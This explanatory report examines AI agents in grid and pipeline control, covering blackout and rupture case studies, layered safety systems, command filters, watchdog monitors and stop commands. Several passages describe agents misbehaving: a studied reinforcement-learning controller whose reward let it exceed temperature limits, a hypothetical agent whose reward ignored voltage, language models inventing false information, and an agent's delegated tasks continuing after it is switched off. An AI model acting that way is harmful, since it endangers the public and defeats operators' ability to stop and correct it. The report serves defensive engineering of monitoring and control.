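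Data centers have batteries and generators to ride through voltage dips. Many also had controls that counted the dips and, typically, moved the whole site to backup power after three within a minute. The site then stayed on backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid at once and did not return for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, which raised its frequency and voltage, but not to dangerous levels. Operators switched off voltage-raising equipment to compensate.

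All the protection on the transmission line had worked correctly. The data centers' controls had also worked from their owners' point of view, because the computers kept running. In the Power Magazine commentary *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an engineer who designs power systems for Amazon Web Services' data centers, blames two protection schemes that nobody had coordinated. Savalia writes that the sites tripped together because companies had copied designs from one campus to the next.

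A larger event followed on July 22, 2026. According to PJM, the region's grid operator, one fault on a 230-kilovolt line led data centers using 2,970 MW to disconnect. This raised the voltage, which led others using 1,099 MW to disconnect too. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW. Its control center reduced generation to restore the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, and the grid had no serious reliability problems.

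An AI agent could not have helped during the dips, which each lasted less than a tenth of a second. But in 2024 about 15 seconds passed between the second dip and the third, so an agent running the transmission line could have canceled the next reconnection attempt if it had known that the data centers were counting the dips. The utility could also have avoided most of the loss without AI by agreeing on compatible settings beforehand.

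An agent could make data centers' return to the grid easier or harder. NERC warns that large blocks of demand can cause new problems if they reconnect without control. If every data center had an agent that reconnected as soon as the voltage looked normal, 1,500 MW could come back as abruptly as it left. In July 2026 federal regulators ordered NERC to file a first set of enforceable standards for computing loads by the end of the year, but PJM doesn't expect the rules on riding through voltage dips until 2027.

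### Spain and Portugal, 2025: rising voltage

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, describes it as the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering net energy. Equipment raises the voltage when supplying reactive power and lowers it when absorbing reactive power. A lightly loaded line tends to have a higher voltage than a heavily loaded one.

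In the half hour before the Iberian blackout, power and voltage on the grid twice began to swing back and forth. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, which follows the investigators' earlier factual report, reports that control rooms responded by reducing exports to France, connecting more lines in southern Spain and changing the operating mode of a direct-current link. The swings died down, but the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, when the voltage was low during the swings. At 12:32 p.m. only about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to switch on the rest manually.

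The collapse took less than half a minute.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

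Many of the generators that tripped had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and tripped more generators. Spain and Portugal lost about 31,500 MW of demand. According to Digital Substation, restoring it took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

ENTSO-E found no single cause for the blackout. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, so the voltage could rise only a little further before protection systems disconnected generators. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, and some conventional plants absorbed less than they should have. At least ten of the disconnections broke the applicable rules, according to Digital Substation. Small solar installations were also disconnecting, and distribution companies could not monitor them in real time.

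Automatic load shedding operated in both countries but could not stop the collapse. Engineers designed it for a shortage of generation, when cutting demand brings the frequency back up. Cutting demand also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

An AI agent's best chance would have been the ten minutes between the end of the second swing and the first trips, when it could have reconnected reactors. But the voltage was still below 420 kilovolts at 12:32, so an agent that responded only to broken limits would have done nothing. To act in time, an agent would have had to predict how little margin was left, using data that omitted much of the rooftop solar.

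The next large loss came 19 seconds after the Granada trip. A simple controller could have switched in reactors in that time, if Spain had fitted them for automatic switching. Language-model agents like GridMind, which needed at least 25 seconds to answer, would have been too slow. An agent could also have made things worse if its training had rewarded it for damping swings and ignored voltage, because it would have learned to do much the same as the control rooms did, perhaps more aggressively.

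### Faster action and shared suppliers

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) warn that a small AI failure can spread through tightly connected systems, and that AI performs badly in situations unlike its training data. But they consider full automation suitable for stopping electrical cascades when people are too slow, provided that independent safeguards exist. They would require a person to approve restoring service afterward, because mistakes at that stage can do great harm and there is usually more time.

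The three events mostly support that division. In Texas, cutting 10,500 MW within 40 minutes probably saved the grid, and quicker cuts would have left more margin. In Spain and Portugal, people had no time to respond once the trips began, and the automatic response was fast but still failed because it was designed for a different problem. Speed helps only when the agent or relay has correctly identified the problem. There is still little evidence that AI can do this. Grid-Agent's quick repairs, for example, were all on simulated grids.

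The events also weaken the claim that AI would bring a new kind of tight coupling to these networks, because identical settings had already coupled Virginia's data centers and voltage had coupled Spain's generators. AI could, however, add a connection through its suppliers. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that companies with no physical connection may share a model, its data or its updates. One bad update could then change how all their agents behave on the same day, and a map of pipes and wires would not show this risk.

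Suppose each of five companies has an agent with a 1 in 100 chance of misjudging a rare event. If their errors are independent, all five will get it wrong about once in 10 billion such events. If they use the same model and receive the same readings, all five could get it wrong once in 100 events. Real agents would fall in between, since companies have different equipment, data and limits. Buying from five vendors may not help much if all five built their products on the same model.

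Thapa and colleagues offer a framework for thinking about such risks but do not measure how often they cause failures. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) make a related argument about concentration, based partly on large outages at cloud computing companies. They add that AI and infrastructure depend on each other, because AI needs data centers, power, water and telecommunications. An agent that helps run a grid might therefore depend on a data center supplied by that grid. In Virginia this would not have mattered at first, since the data centers kept computing on backup power. But a long blackout could exhaust their fuel or break the communications link to the control room.

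Pipeline companies can reduce the shared risk by installing an update at one station first and watching it for some weeks before installing it at others. They can also keep relief valves and local trips on equipment that shares no software with the agent. Even with both measures, a company can't work out how many agents would fail together unless it knows whether the neighboring power grid relies on the same model.

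## Safety systems that can overrule the AI

An AI agent that controls a pipeline for long enough will probably send a dangerous command, because of a bad reading, a wrong model or a badly chosen reward. People and ordinary control software make similar mistakes, so engineers already equip pipelines and process plants with protections that respond to the pressure itself, whatever the controller commands. These protections can also stop an agent's mistakes, as long as they don't rely on the agent's sensors and it can't change their settings.

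### From the relief valve inward

The outermost protection is mechanical. In a spring-loaded relief valve, a spring holds a disc shut until the pressure in the pipe is high enough to push it open. The valve has no network connection, so no command can keep it closed. It can still fail, as the valve at Bellingham did, and it can be too small. Engineers size a relief valve for the largest flow they expect it to divert, but an agent may create a larger flow by running a combination of pumps that staff never used together.

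The first edition of IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's safety standard for process plants, tells designers to look for states that are safe individually but hazardous together, such as several units releasing gas into one flare at the same time (IEC, 2003). Staff tend to adjust one unit at a time, but an agent coordinating a whole site could change all of them within seconds.

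The safety instrumented system comes next. A sensor measures the pressure, logic compares the reading with a trip point, and a valve or switch stops the flow. For each such function, IEC requires a written specification that includes the safe state, the trip point, the response time and the highest acceptable rate of false trips. After a trip, the system normally holds the process in the safe state until someone resets it. Staff also need a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that works even if the system's logic has failed. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, the UK safety regulator's guidance for inspectors, cautions against using one of these systems as the only means of reducing a risk.

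Alarms are weaker because they work only if a person has the time and information to respond. An agent can reduce that time. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. If a safety system detects a fault in itself and needs a person to take a specific action, IEC treats the alarm that alerts them as part of the safety system. An agent that sorts or suppresses alarms for staff should have no access to these alarms.

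The innermost layer is a command filter, software that checks each of the agent's commands before the equipment receives it. A filter can prevent a problem that the outer layers could only stop later. But it is the least independent layer, because it often uses the same readings and computers as the agent.

### What each layer contributes

Suppose an agent sends one dangerous command a year, and two protections stand between that command and an accident. Each fails once in every 100 times it has to act. If their failures are unrelated, the expected number of accidents a year is

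1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one accident in 10,000 years. Now suppose 10 percent of each protection's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a blocked tube that feeds two sensors. Both then fail together 0.1 percent of the time, and each has a 0.9 percent chance of failing for its own reasons:

1 × (0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.0011

That is about 1.1 accidents in 1,000 years, eleven times as many. A third protection with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared cause would still disable all three. Halving the shared portion would cut the accident rate nearly in half.

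The Merrimack Valley accident was a common-cause failure of this kind, because both regulators at Winthrop Avenue relied on the same abandoned main.

Sharing a sensor with the agent can be even worse. If the sensor drifts low, the agent raises the pressure and the safety system doesn't respond. The same fault causes the dangerous command and disables the protection, so the 1-in-100 figure no longer applies. If the sensor drifts this way once in 50 years and there is no other protection, there could be an accident once in 50 years. IEC therefore bars a safety function from sharing a device with ordinary control if the device's failure would create the need for that function, unless analysis shows the overall risk is acceptable.

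The agent's own error rate matters just as much. If it sends a dangerous command every month instead of every year, accidents become twelve times as frequent with the same protections. IEC requires designers to record how often they expect a safety function to be needed and what will trigger it. A company that replaces its staff's decisions with an agent's has changed both assumptions and should redo the calculation, although it will have little data on the agent's error rate at first.

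Engineers describe the strength of a safety function by its safety integrity level, or SIL.

| Level | Fails when needed | Reduces accidents by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 times | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 times | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 times | 10,000 to 100,000 |

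Easton's *Safety Integrity Verification and Validation of a High Integrity Pressure Protection System* explains that the required reduction in risk is set first and determines the safety integrity level (SIL). Suppose a dangerous command occurs once a year, and the company will tolerate one resulting accident in 10,000 years. If a relief valve reduces the risk by a factor of 100, the safety instrumented system has to reduce it by another factor of 100, which is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

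The level applies to the whole chain of sensor, logic and valve, and their chances of failure roughly add up. If the sensor fails 3 times in 1,000, the logic 0.5 times and the valve 6.5 times, the chain fails about 10 times in 1,000. Improving the valve could therefore reduce that figure far more than improving the logic.

IEC also doesn't allow a company to claim that its ordinary control system reduces risk by more than a factor of 10, unless that system meets the requirements for a safety system. The same limit applies to a command filter running in SCADA, however well it does in tests.

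### Keeping the agent out of the safety system

Safety systems used to be physically separate from control systems, but suppliers increasingly connect them. *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), industry guidance from the 61508 Association, describes four ways to arrange the two systems. The last column of this table applies each one to an agent given too much access.

| Arrangement | What control and safety share | What the agent might reach |
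|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing | Nothing in the safety system |
| Interfaced | A simple data link | Whatever the link accepts |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes an engineer's workstation | The tools that program the safety logic |
| Common | The same logic controller | The safety logic itself, if the internal barriers fail |

The air-gapped design is not always better in every respect. Its two halves usually come from different suppliers, so buyers tend to assume that they won't fail for the same reason. The supplier of an integrated product has to address that possibility explicitly, and an outside body certifies the result. But The 61508 Association also warns that the same team may design, change and maintain both systems in an integrated product, and that cybersecurity risks grow with integration.

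A safety system that can overrule an AI agent should have its own sensors and logic, and the agent should have no write access to it. That ban should cover commands to the safety valves, trip points, the bypasses that technicians use during testing, and any workstation that can reprogram the logic. IEC's test of independence is that neither a failure of the ordinary functions nor programming access to them can cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. A language-model agent that writes control code or prepares maintenance orders therefore needs the same restriction as one that moves valves.

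An agent should be able to read the safety system's status so that it knows when a protection is out of service. IEC allows the control and safety systems to exchange operating information if this doesn't compromise safety. When a faulty part has no backup, IEC allows operation to continue during the repair only if other measures make up for the lost protection. Until the repair is finished, a company could narrow the agent's operating envelope or return the agent to advisory operation.

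### Filtering the agent's commands

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives the most detailed international advice on filters. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces it without changes. One design pairs the AI with a simpler conventional controller, and a monitor switches control to the simpler one when it detects a problem.

Detecting trouble in time is difficult. A monitor can look for readings unlike those in the AI's training data, but it may miss a new combination of readings that are each within their normal range. The AI's confidence is a poor guide because learned models can assign high confidence to wrong outputs. The monitor also has to switch control to the backup while the backup can still prevent harm. If the pressure is rising by 2 bar a minute and the backup needs three minutes to slow a compressor, the monitor has to switch by 64 bar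 to keep the pressure from exceeding 70 bar.

A list of forbidden actions is simpler. It might prevent the agent from closing a downstream valve while the pump is running, or from connecting a high-pressure line to a weaker one. Engineers can read and test every rule. But the list covers only dangers that somebody thought of, and a rule about single commands can miss a dangerous sequence. Very tight limits aren't a good solution either because, according to the technical report, the AI's behavior then starts to mimic the limiter, which removes the reason for having the AI.

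A control barrier function instead limits how fast the process may approach a boundary, and it becomes stricter as the boundary gets closer. Take a section of gas pipe with an operating limit of 70 bar, and let p be the measured pressure. The rule could be

permitted rise in bar per minute = 0.1 × (70 − p)

At 68 bar, the filter allows the pressure to rise by at most 0.2 bar a minute. Suppose 100 units of gas are leaving the section, and each unit of inflow above 100 raises the pressure by 0.05 bar a minute. The agent requests an inflow of 120, which would raise the pressure by 1 bar a minute and reach the 70-bar limit in two minutes. The filter divides 0.2 by 0.05 to find that inflow can exceed outflow by 4 units, so it cuts the request to 104.

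The filter would allow 102 units at 69 bar and only 100 at 70 bar, so the pressure approaches the limit without crossing it. At 60 bar or below, the request for 120 would pass unchanged, so the filter leaves the agent free to act when there is plenty of margin.

Now suppose the sensor reads 3 bar low. The true pressure is 68 bar, but the filter receives a reading of 65 and permits an inflow of 110. If the agent's command stays at 120, the true pressure passes 70 bar after about five minutes and keeps rising toward 73, where the sensor reads 70. A safety instrumented system with its own accurate sensor and a trip point of 72 bar would stop the flow after about 16 minutes. If it shared the faulty sensor, it would receive a reading of 69 at that moment and would not trip.

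The filter's model of the pipe also has to be right. If a valve closes downstream and the outflow drops to 60 while the filter's model still uses 100, the pressure will pass 70 bar in about a minute and continue toward 90 bar unless another protection stops it. The mathematical guarantee holds only for the disturbances and equipment limits the designers included. The Bureau of Indian Standards text adds that such filters don't actively steer a system back toward safer conditions, so designers can use them to trigger a conventional controller that does. A filter that works minute by minute can't protect against the sudden 14-bar surge on an oil line described earlier.

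### A compressor controller that could only nudge

In *Reinforcement Learning Supervisory Control with Fuzzy-Logic Reward for Multistage Gas Compression*, Torraca Neto, Giraldo and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to coordinate several linked compressor trains on a simulated Brazilian offshore gas platform. The trains export gas or inject it back underground. The controller received 28 readings and could make small changes to five setpoints, four for pressure and one for the flow through a bypass. It couldn't override the local controllers, the protection against compressor surge or the safety logic, which all stayed in place.

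In the test, gas flow from the wells jumped by 20 kilograms per second. The learned controller reduced the total deviation from the target pressures and flows by about 54 percent compared with fixed setpoints. It performed within 4 to 5 percent of a predictive controller that tested possible actions on a model of the plant, and it used about one fifty-fifth of the computing time.

But the learned controller broke the temperature limits on the compressors' outlets more often than either alternative. It had 80 to 90 percent more violations than the predictive controller, and their total size was about 40 percent greater. The main reason was the reward, which penalized excessive temperatures but allowed better pressure control to outweigh the penalty, as in the gas network controller by Guo and colleagues. The learned controller's strong corrections right after the jump in flow heated the gas.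 Torraca Neto and colleagues conclude that a real installation would need hard limits or a filter on the controller's actions.

Limiting the size of each step is a weak safeguard on its own because small steps add up. A controller allowed to raise a setpoint by 0.01 bar every ten seconds could raise it by 3.6 bar in an hour. The controller in the study lost reward for straying far from normal setpoints, but gains elsewhere could outweigh that penalty too. The operating envelope described earlier therefore limits a setpoint's total range as well as its rate of change.

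The evidence also comes from a simplified model with only one type of disturbance and no sensor noise or worn equipment. Each training run simulated 300 seconds of operation, but the test disturbance came at 400 seconds, so the controller may have had little practice with that situation. That makes its pressure control more impressive, but its temperature violations may be weaker evidence of how well a better-trained controller could perform.

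### San Bruno: protection that worked on a pipe that didn't

The 2010 San Bruno explosion began with a sensor error like the one in the filter example. Workers for Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) were working on a backup power supply at the Milpitas Terminal, about 39 miles from the rupture. According to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* (2010), the supply delivered about 7 volts or less to the control equipment instead of 24. The NTSB's final investigation found that the power problem had produced false low-pressure readings, so the control system opened the regulating valves to raise a pressure that was already high enough. The NTSB had first reported that a regulating valve lost its signal and opened fully.

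Backup valves then limited the pressure to about 386 psi, below the 400 psi that PG&E gave as the maximum allowable pressure. The valves needed no electronic input, according to California's utility regulator, the CPUC, so the electrical fault that misled the control system didn't affect them.

The pipe broke anyway, at 6:11 p.m. on September 9. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) describes a poorly welded section with a seam flaw that was visible when it was installed in 1956. The flaw grew over the years until the rise in pressure split the pipe. The fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes.

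The backup valves worked, but the limit they enforced was too high for that piece of pipe. No filter or safety instrumented system using the 400 psi figure would have prevented the rupture either. A pressure test, in which a company fills a pipe with water and raises the pressure above the planned maximum, would probably have exposed the defect. Federal rules required such a test after construction but exempted pipelines built before 1970.

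This makes the pressure limit one of the most important inputs to an agent, and one the agent can't easily check. The danger grows if a company uses an agent to run its lines closer to their limits, as CruxOCM's executives propose. A line that usually ran well below an incorrect limit might then spend most of its time near it. Before letting an agent do this, the company should check that each section's limit is based on a pressure test or inspection of the pipe as it is today.

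### What the security agencies advise

The voluntary guidance that CISA and eight partner agencies published in December 2025 has four principles: understand AI, decide whether to use it, govern and test it, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. It recommends that a company check whether an established tool already does the job before installing AI. The company should also ask suppliers where their products contain AI, whether the products work without a constant internet connection, and whether it can switch the AI features off. Suppliers should tell customers if they learn that the AI can give improper advice or take improper actions.

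Testing should begin on purpose-built test equipment and move to live operation only after enough success there. During operation, the company should log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. It should also know how the rate of false alarms compares with the rate of real events, the comparison that showed most leak alarms were false. Staff should keep practicing manual operation and learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or what they can see and hear on site.

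The agencies also recommend setting thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control, and having a way to bypass or replace the AI if it fails. How the plant should operate after that is a separate design problem. The agencies want companies to add the AI's possible failures to their existing safety and incident procedures.

The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI lasting access back in. That works well for a tool that recommends compressor settings, but it is hard to reconcile with closed-loop operation, because an agent that moves valves needs some way to send commands. A reasonable compromise is a narrow channel that carries only a few permitted setpoints, with a filter on the control network's side.

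The agencies warn against letting language models make safety decisions because the models may invent plausible but false information. Under this guidance, a language model could still search maintenance records or propose a compressor schedule. But it isn't always obvious which pipeline decisions concern safety. Closing a valve to reroute gas can be routine, or it can put out the pilot lights in thousands of homes. A company that follows the guidance would need to classify the commands before the agent starts work, because letting the agent classify them would itself delegate a safety decision.

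### Standards that are still catching up

A company can't yet settle these questions by buying a product certified to a mature standard for AI in safety functions. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes risks and methods but doesn't set requirements. It says that established functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

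The technical report sorts AI by how it is used and by how well engineers can demonstrate its safety. AI that makes decisions inside a safety function is at the most demanding level of use. A pipeline agent outside the safety system could still affect safety by changing how often that system has to act, which puts it at an intermediate level. To reach the least demanding level, the company would have to show that the agent has no effect on the safety function, which would be difficult for an agent whose job is to change the pressure.

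The technical report divides AI into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first, and engineers can fill the gaps for the second with extra tests and safeguards. For the third, according to the report, no adequate method was known in 2024. The report says deep learning models will probably fall mostly into the second and third classes. The learned controller on the offshore platform would therefore need a lot of extra evidence, even though it never touches the safety logic.

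A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will turn part of this into requirements. Its first part covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing from the German standards body DIN. The conventional safety functions may matter most for pipelines. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, describes a second part that gives guidance. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, gives examples of application. Voting on its committee draft closed on April 11, 2026.

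### The case for letting AI act in an emergency

Keeping a person in control can also lead to deaths. At San Bruno, one control room operator later said it took less than seven minutes to realize the line had broken. More than 40 minutes after the rupture, a colleague still thought the fire came from a smaller local line. Staff could close some valves remotely but didn't do so until 7:29 p.m. Two mechanics had reported to a company yard by 6:35, left at 7:06 on their own initiative, and closed the nearest valves by hand at 7:30 and 7:46.

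The NTSB disagreed with a 2006 PG&E memo, which argued that faster valves would make little difference because most of the damage from a rupture happens in the first 30 seconds. Gas kept feeding the fire, which spread to more homes and kept firefighters out of the area. A PG&E manager told investigators that remote-controlled valves could have saved about an hour.

An automatic valve could have been faster still. At one station the pressure fell from 386 to 200 psi in three minutes, which was more than enough to trigger an ordinary automatic shutoff valve downstream of the break. One upstream would probably have closed too. This is good evidence for automatic action in a large rupture, but a fixed rule would have been enough without an AI agent.

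AI could help more with the false closures that have made companies reluctant to install such valves. In 2011, suppliers already offered valves that tracked a line's usual pressure changes to distinguish them from a rupture, and that let staff override the closure. These valves close unless someone intervenes, so they can act even when control room staff are confused. A learned detector could compare many more readings, but like any leak alarm it would need confirmation from separate instruments, such as a rapid fall in pressure at a second station.

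A sensible first step is to let the agent trigger an emergency shutdown but not block, delay or reset one. If the agent also uses a separate input to the safety system, it can't stop the existing protections from working. It can still cause unnecessary shutdowns, so the company has to decide when stopping is clearly safer than carrying on.

A language-model agent could have helped at San Bruno without making any safety decision. It could have matched the falling pressure with reports of the fire, shown staff which valves would isolate the break, and told them that two mechanics were already waiting at the yard.

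## What should happen when the AI fails or is switched off

An AI agent can crash, lose its data or start sending commands that its filter has to block, and staff may switch it off because they no longer trust it. Oil or gas keeps moving through the pipe, so engineers have to choose in advance what will take control. Stopping the flow may be right for a ruptured oil line, but it could endanger people if done on a line that supplies a city with gas in winter.

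### Open, closed or unchanged

A valve's fail position is where it goes when it loses power or its control signal. A spring can push the valve open or closed, or the valve can stay where it was. Engineers look for the position that would do the least harm if nobody could move the valve for several hours.

| Equipment | Common choice | Reason | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainline valve | Unchanged | A power cut is no sign of a broken pipe | After a rupture, nobody can close it remotely unless it has its own stored energy |
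| Powered valve on a relief path | Open | Excess pressure can escape | The tank it leads to can overflow |
| Regulator feeding a city's gas network | Open, with a second regulator behind it | Homes keep their gas | If both fail, the pressure in homes rises, as in the Merrimack Valley |
| Compressor | The machine stops and its recycle valve opens | This protects the machine from surge | Pressure downstream starts to fall |

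These positions don't help much when only the agent fails. The valves still have power and the PLCs still have signals, so each station keeps the last setpoint it received. That is often best for a few minutes but may become unsafe within hours. Suppose the agent was running the 50-mile gas section from the earlier example 10 percent short of supply and planned to refill it before the evening peak. If the agent stops, the section loses 50 psi in about 100 minutes and nothing refills it. The stations should therefore hold their last setpoints only for a limited time, then move to settings that engineers have already checked for the season and level of demand.

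For an oil line that may have ruptured, the safe state is usually a full stop. Once the pumps are off and the valves are closed, only the oil between the valves can escape, and customers can draw on tanks for a while. In August 2020 a Colonial Pipeline employee in North Carolina confirmed that fuel was coming out of the ground, and the control center began shutting down both lines in the area a minute later. The response was far slower in November 2023, when an oil line off the Louisiana coast spilled an estimated 1.1 million gallons, according to JD Supra's *Federal Pipeline Agency Opens 2026 With Record Civil Penalty*. S&P Global reports that the NTSB found the data system failed to alert staff for more than 11 hours and that a slow control room response made the spill larger.

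Stopping an undamaged gas line in winter can do more harm than the agent's failure. Homes lose heat, and if pilot lights go out, the gas company has to visit every building before and after it restores the pressure. Two 20-minute visits to each of 10,000 buildings would take about 6,700 hours, or more than three days for 200 technicians working 10 hours a day. But a ruptured line still needs to be isolated quickly, so the fallback should depend on the state of the pipe as well as the state of the agent.

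### Detecting a failure and taking over

A watchdog timer detects when an agent has stopped sending signals. The timer counts down from a set time, and the agent must keep resetting it by sending a regular signal called a heartbeat. If the count reaches zero, conventional automation takes over.

If the agent sends a heartbeat every 15 seconds and the link loses 1 in 1,000, a timer that trips after a single loss would trip almost six times a day. A timer that waits for three losses in a row would trip about once in 475 years if the losses were independent, though real losses tend to cluster. The 45-second wait does little harm on a gas line with 20 minutes of margin, but it is far too long to prevent a pressure surge on an oil line, which needs local protection anyway.

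An agent can also malfunction while its heartbeat continues. The monitor should check how old the readings behind each command are, how often the agent reverses its own decisions, and how many commands the filter blocks. A single blocked command may be a reasonable request made close to a limit, but ten in an hour suggest that the agent's model of the pipeline is no longer accurate. CISA lets each company set the thresholds for returning to conventional control.

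When the agent crosses a threshold, the system should block its new commands and cancel any that the equipment has not started. Giving each command an expiry time helps. Suppose the agent orders a station to raise its outlet pressure just as the link fails. Ten minutes later the link recovers and delivers the order, but by then someone has closed a valve downstream. A station that rejects commands more than 30 seconds old would ignore the late order, provided its clock agrees with the agent's. The time limit should apply only to starting an action, because a valve that stopped halfway when its command expired could leave the line in an unplanned state.

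The change of controller can itself disturb the line. Suppose the agent is holding a control valve 62 percent open, while the conventional PID controller, which has been idle for a week, has calculated 35 percent. Switching directly would move the valve by more than a quarter of its travel at once. To avoid that, engineers have the idle controller track the valve's real position. The controller's output is the sum of its three corrections, so at the moment of transfer the software sets the one for accumulated error to

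accumulated error term = current valve position − the other two terms

If the other two terms add up to 5 percentage points, the accumulated term starts at 57, so the valve does not move. The controller can then bring the pressure gradually to a known setpoint. At 10 psi a minute, going from 940 to 900 psi takes four minutes.

When the agent stops, the screen should show staff what task the agent was carrying out, which commands the equipment has and hasn't confirmed, and how long the line has before it reaches a limit. An alarm reading "AI unavailable" is not enough. If the agent was rerouting gas, for example, staff need to know at once that the new route is only partly open and the old one must stay open.

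An agent that comes back online should not regain control automatically. Someone should first find out why it failed. The agent should then discard its old plan, take fresh readings and run in shadow mode, without sending its commands, while staff compare its choices with those of the conventional controls. If an unusual flow pattern caused the failure, an hour of normal flow in shadow mode proves very little, so the comparison should include a replay of the readings from the failure.

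### Canceling what the agent has started

Switching off an agent does not necessarily stop the tasks it has already set in motion. In a November 2026 column for Water Online, *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, Gleb Tsipursky argues that a stop command should cover those tasks too.

Suppose that at 2:00 p.m. an agent on an oil line schedules a pump to start at 2:05 and a valve on the old route to close at 2:10. It also asks a second agent to arrange lower deliveries to a factory. Staff switch off the first agent at 2:03. If the schedule is stored in another program, the valve still closes at 2:10, but the first agent is no longer running to check the pump. The second agent may still reduce the factory's deliveries for a plan that no longer exists.

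A conventional controller has a fixed list of outputs, so engineers can work out in advance what a stop order must reach. This is harder with a language-model agent. Zhang, Sun and colleagues point out that it decides while running which tools to use and which other agents to delegate to. The company therefore needs a record of each task as the agent creates it. One way to keep this record is to label every command with the job it belongs to. When staff cancel the job, the gateway into the control network rejects every command with that label, even if the agent and those it delegated to are still running.

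The gateway can't recall an email to a repair crew or release capacity that the agent has booked on a neighboring pipeline, so a person has to follow up on those. A stop order also shouldn't freeze every piece of equipment in mid-movement. If the agent is stopped while switching routes, with the old route half closed and the new one not yet open, the safe response is to reopen the old one. Engineers should decide in advance, for each point in a multi-step operation, whether a stop means finishing, holding or going back.

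### Ohio, 2003: alarms that stopped without warning

Monitoring software can also fail silently. At about 2:14 p.m. on August 14, 2003, the alarm software stalled at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. The control system kept collecting mostly valid data but raised no more alarms. The staff got no warning that the alarm software had stopped, so the lack of alarms made the grid look healthy.

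At 2:32 a neighboring utility phoned to say that a line between the two companies had tripped and reconnected. The FirstEnergy operator, who had no alarm for it, dismissed the report. At 2:41 the main server failed, and its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Both failures automatically paged the company's computer staff, who did not tell the control room. By 3:08 they had restarted the main server, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running, but the alarm program was still frozen.

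Between 3:05 and 3:42, three major transmission lines failed after touching overgrown trees. Control room staff told the computer staff about the missing alarms at 3:42, almost an hour and a half after the alarms had stopped. The two groups considered fully restarting the control system but decided against it, because the grid was already precarious and a restart would have left them with even less information. The failures spread across the northeastern US and Canada and left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

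NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to a lack of awareness that resulted from inadequate tools and backups, although the broken alarms did not cause the tree contacts and the regional grid operator's tools were also working poorly. If the system had generated an artificial alarm every minute and a separate device had checked that it reached the operators' screens, staff would have known that the alarms had failed by about 2:16. They would have had almost 50 minutes before the first of the three lines failed, enough time to assign people to watch the raw readings and call the neighboring utilities.

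An AI agent's monitor needs the same kind of end-to-end test. A heartbeat signal may come from a small routine that keeps running after the agent's decision-making part has frozen, much as FirstEnergy's diagnostics passed while its alarms weren't working. A better monitor sends the agent a made-up reading with a known correct response, keeps this test clearly separate from live commands, and checks the agent's answer.

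The failed backup is also a reason not to use a second copy of the agent as the fallback. If the first agent stalls because of unusual readings or corrupted memory, a copy given the same readings or memory will probably stall too. Conventional controllers with fixed setpoints can do less, but they don't share the agent's memory, and they can already be running when the agent fails.

### Colonial Pipeline, 2021: the cost of a precaution

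On May 7, 2021, Colonial Pipeline discovered that hackers had locked some of its business computers and were demanding a ransom. The pipe was undamaged, but the company shut down its entire 5,500-mile fuel system in case the attackers could also reach the pipeline's controls. The system supplies about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. By the time Colonial began restarting it on May 12, many gas stations in the Southeast had run out of fuel.

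A year later PHMSA proposed a civil penalty of $986,400 for failures in control room management. It alleged that Colonial had not prepared adequately to restart and run the line manually, which could have endangered the pipe and prolonged the shutdown. In *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*, the law firm Vinson & Elkins objects that PHMSA did not address whether Colonial should have kept pumping when outsiders might have been able to seize control. The firm argues that the penalty gives companies under attack a reason not to shut down.

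That objection has some merit, because a company deciding within minutes can't know how far an intruder has got. But PHMSA's complaint was about preparation. A company that has practiced manual operation can more readily shut down early, because it knows how to restart. So the penalty could also make precautionary shutdowns easier, if companies respond by preparing.

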